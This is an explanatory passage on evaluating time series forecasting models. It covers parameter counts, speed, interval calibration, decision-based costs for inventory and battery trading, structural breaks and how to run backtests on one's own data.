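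Many papers report only the number of parameters, and even that can be unreliable. Ait Yahia and colleagues found that one paper gives FITS, a small frequency-based model, 462 parameters on the Electricity data, while another gives it 133,600, a factor of 289. The papers used different forecast horizons, but in the official code that difference changes the count by less than a factor of two. The largest gap between a published count and the code was a factor of 124, for SparseTSF on Traffic (17,949 against 145). Some papers may have counted a separate copy of the weights for each variable, but they don't say so.

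Even a correct count is a poor guide to speed. These are some of the figures that Ait Yahia and colleagues take from the 2025 paper on TimeBase, a very small linear model. They are for 720-step forecasts of Electricity:

| Model | Parameters | CPU time per sample | Training memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| TimeBase | 390 | 0.98 ms | 89 MB |
| SparseTSF | 1,000 | 2.59 ms | 125 MB |
| Informer | 22.45 million | 73 ms | not listed |
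| PatchTST | 8.69 million | 249 ms | 18 GB |

PatchTST has fewer than half as many parameters as Informer but takes more than three times as long to make a forecast. Making 10,000 forecasts one after another would take 42 minutes with PatchTST and 26 seconds with SparseTSF. In a separate comparison, PatchTST and SparseTSF had almost the same MSE on Electricity (0.169 and 0.168), but PatchTST had a lower MSE on Traffic (0.394 against 0.413).

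Hardware can also rule out a model. In *Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware*, Simeone (2026) forecast Texas electricity demand on a laptop with 16 GB of memory and no graphics processor. TimesFM was too slow to include, and Lag-Llama ran out of memory on long histories.

Shao and colleagues published training times with their BasicTS results, but such figures are uncommon. Hyndman says benchmarks rarely report inference time or total computing cost, and Ait Yahia and colleagues say the same of energy use.

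### How often do outcomes fall inside the intervals?

An 80% prediction interval runs from the 0.1 quantile to the 0.9 quantile. Its coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside it, which should be close to 80%. A model is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen.

A model can have a good CRPS and still be badly calibrated. Suppose model A's errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10, but the model states a standard deviation of 5. Its 80% intervals are half as wide as they should be and contain only 48% of outcomes. Model B's errors have a standard deviation of 12, which it states correctly, so its intervals contain 80%. If the stated standard deviation is $s$ and the true one is $\sigma$, the expected score is

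$$\mathrm{CRPS} = \sqrt{\frac{2(s^2 + \sigma^2)}{\pi}} - \frac{s}{\sqrt{\pi}}$$

This gives 6.10 for A and 6.77 for B, so A ranks higher. With the right standard deviation, A's score would improve only to 5.64. A leaderboard based on CRPS therefore gives developers a fairly weak incentive to fix their intervals.

*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) checks 14 models on GIFT-Eval's 55 short tasks. For each of the nine quantiles, the researchers compared the share of outcomes below it with the share that there should have been. The table gives the average gap in percentage points, first with all future steps pooled and then with each step checked separately:

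| Model | All steps pooled | Each step separately |
|---|---|---|
| Moirai-Large | 4.8 | 7.8 |
| TiRex | 5.0 | 8.0 |
| Chronos-2 | 6.4 | 9.2 |
| TimesFM-2.5 | 7.4 | 10.1 |
| Chronos-T5-Base | 10.2 | 12.4 |
| Sundial | 14.7 | 16.8 |

Sundial's 80% intervals contained only 40% of outcomes. The models also rank differently on calibration than on accuracy, since the original Moirai is better calibrated here than Chronos-2 and TimesFM-2.5.

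The values in the second column are larger because errors at different steps can cancel. If an 80% interval covers 95% of outcomes in the first hour and 65% in the last, the average is exactly 80%. Errors can also cancel between high and low forecasts. When Moirai-Small predicted peaks in hourly air pollution, 27% of outcomes, rather than 10%, fell below its 0.1 quantile, so its predicted peaks were too high.

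An earlier study, *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025), found that five foundation models were better calibrated than two baselines and not systematically over- or underconfident, a more positive result. However, it pooled all forecast steps, and a model can be better calibrated than a baseline and still have intervals that are too narrow for planning.

The forecast horizon matters too. In *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models*, Michael, Symeonides and Trihinas tested six foundation models on three series: vehicle counts at a Romanian junction, Polish electricity data and a US share index fund. They measured how far the share of outcomes outside the 80% prediction interval was from the expected 20%.

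On the vehicle counts, TimesFM was almost perfectly calibrated ten seconds ahead. At a horizon of 1,800 seconds, it was off by 73 percentage points, with 93% of outcomes falling outside its intervals. For Moirai 2.0, 76% of outcomes fell outside. Toto was off by only 7 points, and Chronos-2 and TiRex stayed within 6 at every horizon. But the recording lasts about two hours, and the study's rules allow only two test windows at the longest horizon, so an unusual half hour could account for much of this.

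The Polish data cover 17 months and are better evidence. TiRex was off by 1 to 4 points, while Sundial was off by about 45, close to its result on GIFT-Eval. PatchTST did about as badly as Sundial, but Michael and colleagues had shrunk it to one layer to match the speed of the foundation models, so this isn't a fair test of trained networks.

Good calibration on one kind of data doesn't guarantee it on another. *ISOMORPH* (2026) uses a simulated supply chain, where Moirai's 80% intervals contained 80% to 84% of demand outcomes, but the foundation models' coverage varied widely for the order backlog. Intervals that Iyer and Dabbeeru built from each model's past errors contained 79% of sales for single items in single stores, but only 65% to 68% for whole stores. A planner could safely use these intervals to order an item, but not to decide how many staff a store needs.

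A forecaster can correct some of this miscalibration without retraining the model. If only 80% of past outcomes fell below the model's 0.9 quantile, the forecaster can instead use a higher quantile that 90% of them fell below. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration* fitted such corrections on the earliest 20% of the test windows and checked them on the rest. On daily Seattle traffic, the coverage of Chronos-2's 90% intervals rose from 77% to 91%. Across all models and datasets, the correction reduced the pooled gap by 37% but the step-by-step gap by only 19%, because it shifts every step in the same direction. It improved the step-by-step gap in 62% of cases, so it needs checking on later data before use.

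### Which number should a shop order?

Suppose a shop loses 4 euros for every unit of demand it can't meet and 1 euro for every unit left over. One more unit in the order costs 1 euro if it stays unsold and saves 4 euros if a customer wants it. Ordering more pays as long as demand is more than 20% likely to exceed the order, so the best order is the 0.8 quantile. In general, the best quantile is

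$$q^* = \frac{\text{cost of a missing unit}}{\text{cost of a missing unit} + \text{cost of a leftover unit}} = \frac{4}{4 + 1} = 0.8$$

If demand is equally likely to be 80, 90, 100, 110 or 120, ordering the median of 100 costs 30 euros a day on average. Ordering 110, a 0.8 quantile, costs 20.

The model with the lower MASE can therefore be the more expensive one. Suppose two models make these forecasts for the same shop:

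| Model | Median | 0.8 quantile | Average absolute error | Average cost of ordering the 0.8 quantile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 102 | 12 | 28 euros |
| B | 105 | 110 | 13 | 20 euros |

Model A has the better median forecast and so the lower MASE, but model B saves the shop 8 euros a day. The cost is exactly 2.5 times the quantile loss at 0.8, so the shop could rank models by that loss alone. The CRPS averages this loss with the losses at eight other quantiles, which don't affect this order.

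### Does lower error save money in practice?

Iyer and Dabbeeru simulated this decision on real sales, using the same costs. They compared LightGBM with a "world model", a network that carries each item's state forward under the planned prices and promotions. The table shows how far the world model's results were above or below LightGBM's on four of the nine datasets. The first column is a scaled squared error averaged over all levels, from single items to the whole chain. The CRPS is for single items in single stores, the level at which the shop places its orders.

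| Data | Overall error | CRPS by item and store | Ordering cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese | −5.6% | +7.9% | +7.7% |
| M5 | +1.7% | −2.7% | −2.8% |
| Favorita | −4.5% | −4.1% | −4.8% |
| Breakfast at the Frat | −0.8% | −0.4% | +1.5% |

On the cheese dataset, the world model had the lower overall error but cost 7.7% more. The model with the lower overall error was the cheaper one on five of the nine datasets, barely better than chance, while the model with the lower item-level CRPS was cheaper on eight. So an ordinary probabilistic score can be a good guide if it is measured at the level at which the company makes decisions. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from measuring at that level and how much from scoring the whole distribution. The simulation also leaves out delivery times and stock carried over to the next day, and it has no cost results for foundation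 models.

In *Beyond Accuracy*, Marik, Saha and Chatterjee (2026) set orders equal to the point forecast for food sales in the M5 data. An LSTM, a recurrent network, had the lowest error, and it was also cheapest when a missing unit cost twice as much as a leftover one. When a missing unit cost five or ten times as much, a convolutional network was cheaper by 0.8% and 1.9% respectively, because its forecasts were higher. The published averages imply that it left slightly more stock unsold than the LSTM (0.70 units a day against 0.63) and ran short slightly less (0.60 against 0.62). With shortages this expensive, the shop should have ordered a high quantile from either model, and Marik and colleagues suggest quantile forecasts as the next step.

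Theodorou, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos (2025), in *Forecast accuracy and inventory performance*, also note that the link between accuracy and inventory costs may often be weak. *Aligning the Evaluation of Probabilistic Predictions with Downstream Value* (2025) uses the example of a seafood distributor and builds a score based on the ordering decision. On average, this score's rank correlation with profits was 58% higher than that of the CRPS.

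A battery owner profits by buying electricity in cheap hours and selling it in expensive ones. *When Forecast Accuracy Fails* (2026) argues that forecasting the order of the prices correctly therefore matters more than forecasting their level. A forecast that is 20 euros too high in every hour has a large error but can still lead to the right trades.

Once trading has a cost, the size of the price difference matters too. *Forecast Projection and Decision Regret* (2026) gives an example in which the real prices are 5 and then 10, the forecast is 7 and 14, and buying and selling costs 4 in total. The forecast difference of 7 exceeds the cost, so the owner trades and earns 1. If the market has a price cap of 10, an analyst might cut the second forecast from 14 to 10. This reduces the mean squared error from 10 to 2, but the forecast difference is now only 3, so the owner doesn't trade and earns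 nothing.

Lipiecki and Weron (2026), in *Foundation models for electricity price forecasting and battery arbitrage*, compared nine foundation model variants with two specialised price models in Germany, Poland and Spain. They conclude that foundation models can't replace the specialised ones everywhere, and that their value depends on the model and the decision.

Profit has weaknesses as a score, however. *Probabilistic Forecasting for Day-ahead Electricity Prices, Battery Trading Strategies* (2026) warns that quite different forecasts can lead to similar profits, which makes it hard to tell good models from bad. The best forecast for a one-hour battery may also be unsuitable for a four-hour one, so someone who might change the battery later should look at the general scores as well.

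### Structural breaks and unexpected failures

Hyndman lists things that benchmarks rarely report, including robustness to structural breaks and how users can detect and explain failures. A structural break is a lasting change in how a series behaves, for example when a competitor opens next door.

Simeone used the lockdown of March and April 2020, when Texas electricity demand fell by 15% to 20%, as one of three test periods. Testing on well-known disruptions has two problems. Foundation models released since then may have been pretrained on pandemic data, and the recorded data may not measure demand. During the winter storm of February 2021, heating first raised demand in Texas, and then the grid operator cut customers off, so recorded use fell because supply was limited. Sales data similarly understate demand for a product that has sold out.

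After a break, older data can mislead a model, so it helps if the model can forecast from a short history. With one week of Texas data, Chronos-Bolt had a day-ahead MASE of 0.378, compared with 0.667 for seasonal naive and 2.35 for a seasonal ARIMA model. With twelve weeks, ARIMA almost caught up, at 0.37 against Chronos-Bolt's 0.315. But a model that forecasts well from a short history may still fail to detect a break. If one occurs ten weeks into a twelve-week history, the model has to detect that the first ten weeks no longer apply.

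Breaks also undermine tuning. On the exchange-rate data, Ait Yahia and colleagues fitted a linear model to forecast 720 days ahead and got an MSE of 0.916, compared with 0.810 for repeating the last value. When they used the validation data to choose from a wider range of settings, the test error rose to 1.10, because the settings that suited the validation years didn't suit later ones.

A model can also fail for reasons unrelated to breaks, such as how its output is turned into a point forecast. Iyer and Dabbeeru used Timestral, which ranks near the top of several leaderboards, to forecast weekly painkiller sales given the planned prices and promotions. Its scaled error was 13.9, compared with 0.72 for TimesFM with the same inputs and 1.37 for seasonal naive. They had used the mean of Timestral's output as the point forecast, and a few extreme upper quantiles dominated that mean. The median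 might have worked much better, but a company that ordered stock based on the mean would have bought far too much.

### Backtesting on one's own data

Hyndman advises organisations to run a rolling evaluation on their own data instead of relying on a vendor's or a public leaderboard. Unpublished company data also can't be in a model's pretraining data, although related public series might be. For a supermarket that orders stock every day, such a backtest could work as follows:

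1. The analysts write down the decision, including when the shop orders, which days the order has to cover, and what missing and leftover units cost.
2. They choose a cut-off in each week of at least one full year. For each one, they reconstruct what the shop knew that day, such as the weather forecast and not the weather that followed.
3. They run seasonal naive, a well-implemented combination of statistical methods, LightGBM and one or two foundation models on the hardware the shop would use, and they record the running time.
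4. They compare the models' ordering costs week by week, because one extraordinary week can decide an average. They also check coverage separately for fast and slow sellers and for each day ahead.
5. They choose a model on the earlier weeks and test the choice once on the last two or three months, which they have kept aside.

The last step guards against choosing a model that did well by luck. In Iyer and Dabbeeru's main tests, averaging the forecasts of LightGBM and the world model gave the lowest error in 22 of 27 combinations of dataset and level. On the held-out final periods, the average was the most accurate on only three of eight datasets, though never the least accurate. They advise others to rerun every comparison on their own data and to include the models that lost.

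Once the model is in use, the shop can keep running seasonal naive beside it with little extra computation. If both errors rise together, the data have probably become harder to forecast. If only the model's error rises, the model or its inputs need checking. The shop can also check coverage. Over 50 days, about ten outcomes should fall outside a one-day-ahead 80% interval. If the days are roughly independent, 18 or more misses would happen by chance less than 1% of the time. The shop should count days, not products, because a single heatwave can push hundreds of products outside their intervals.
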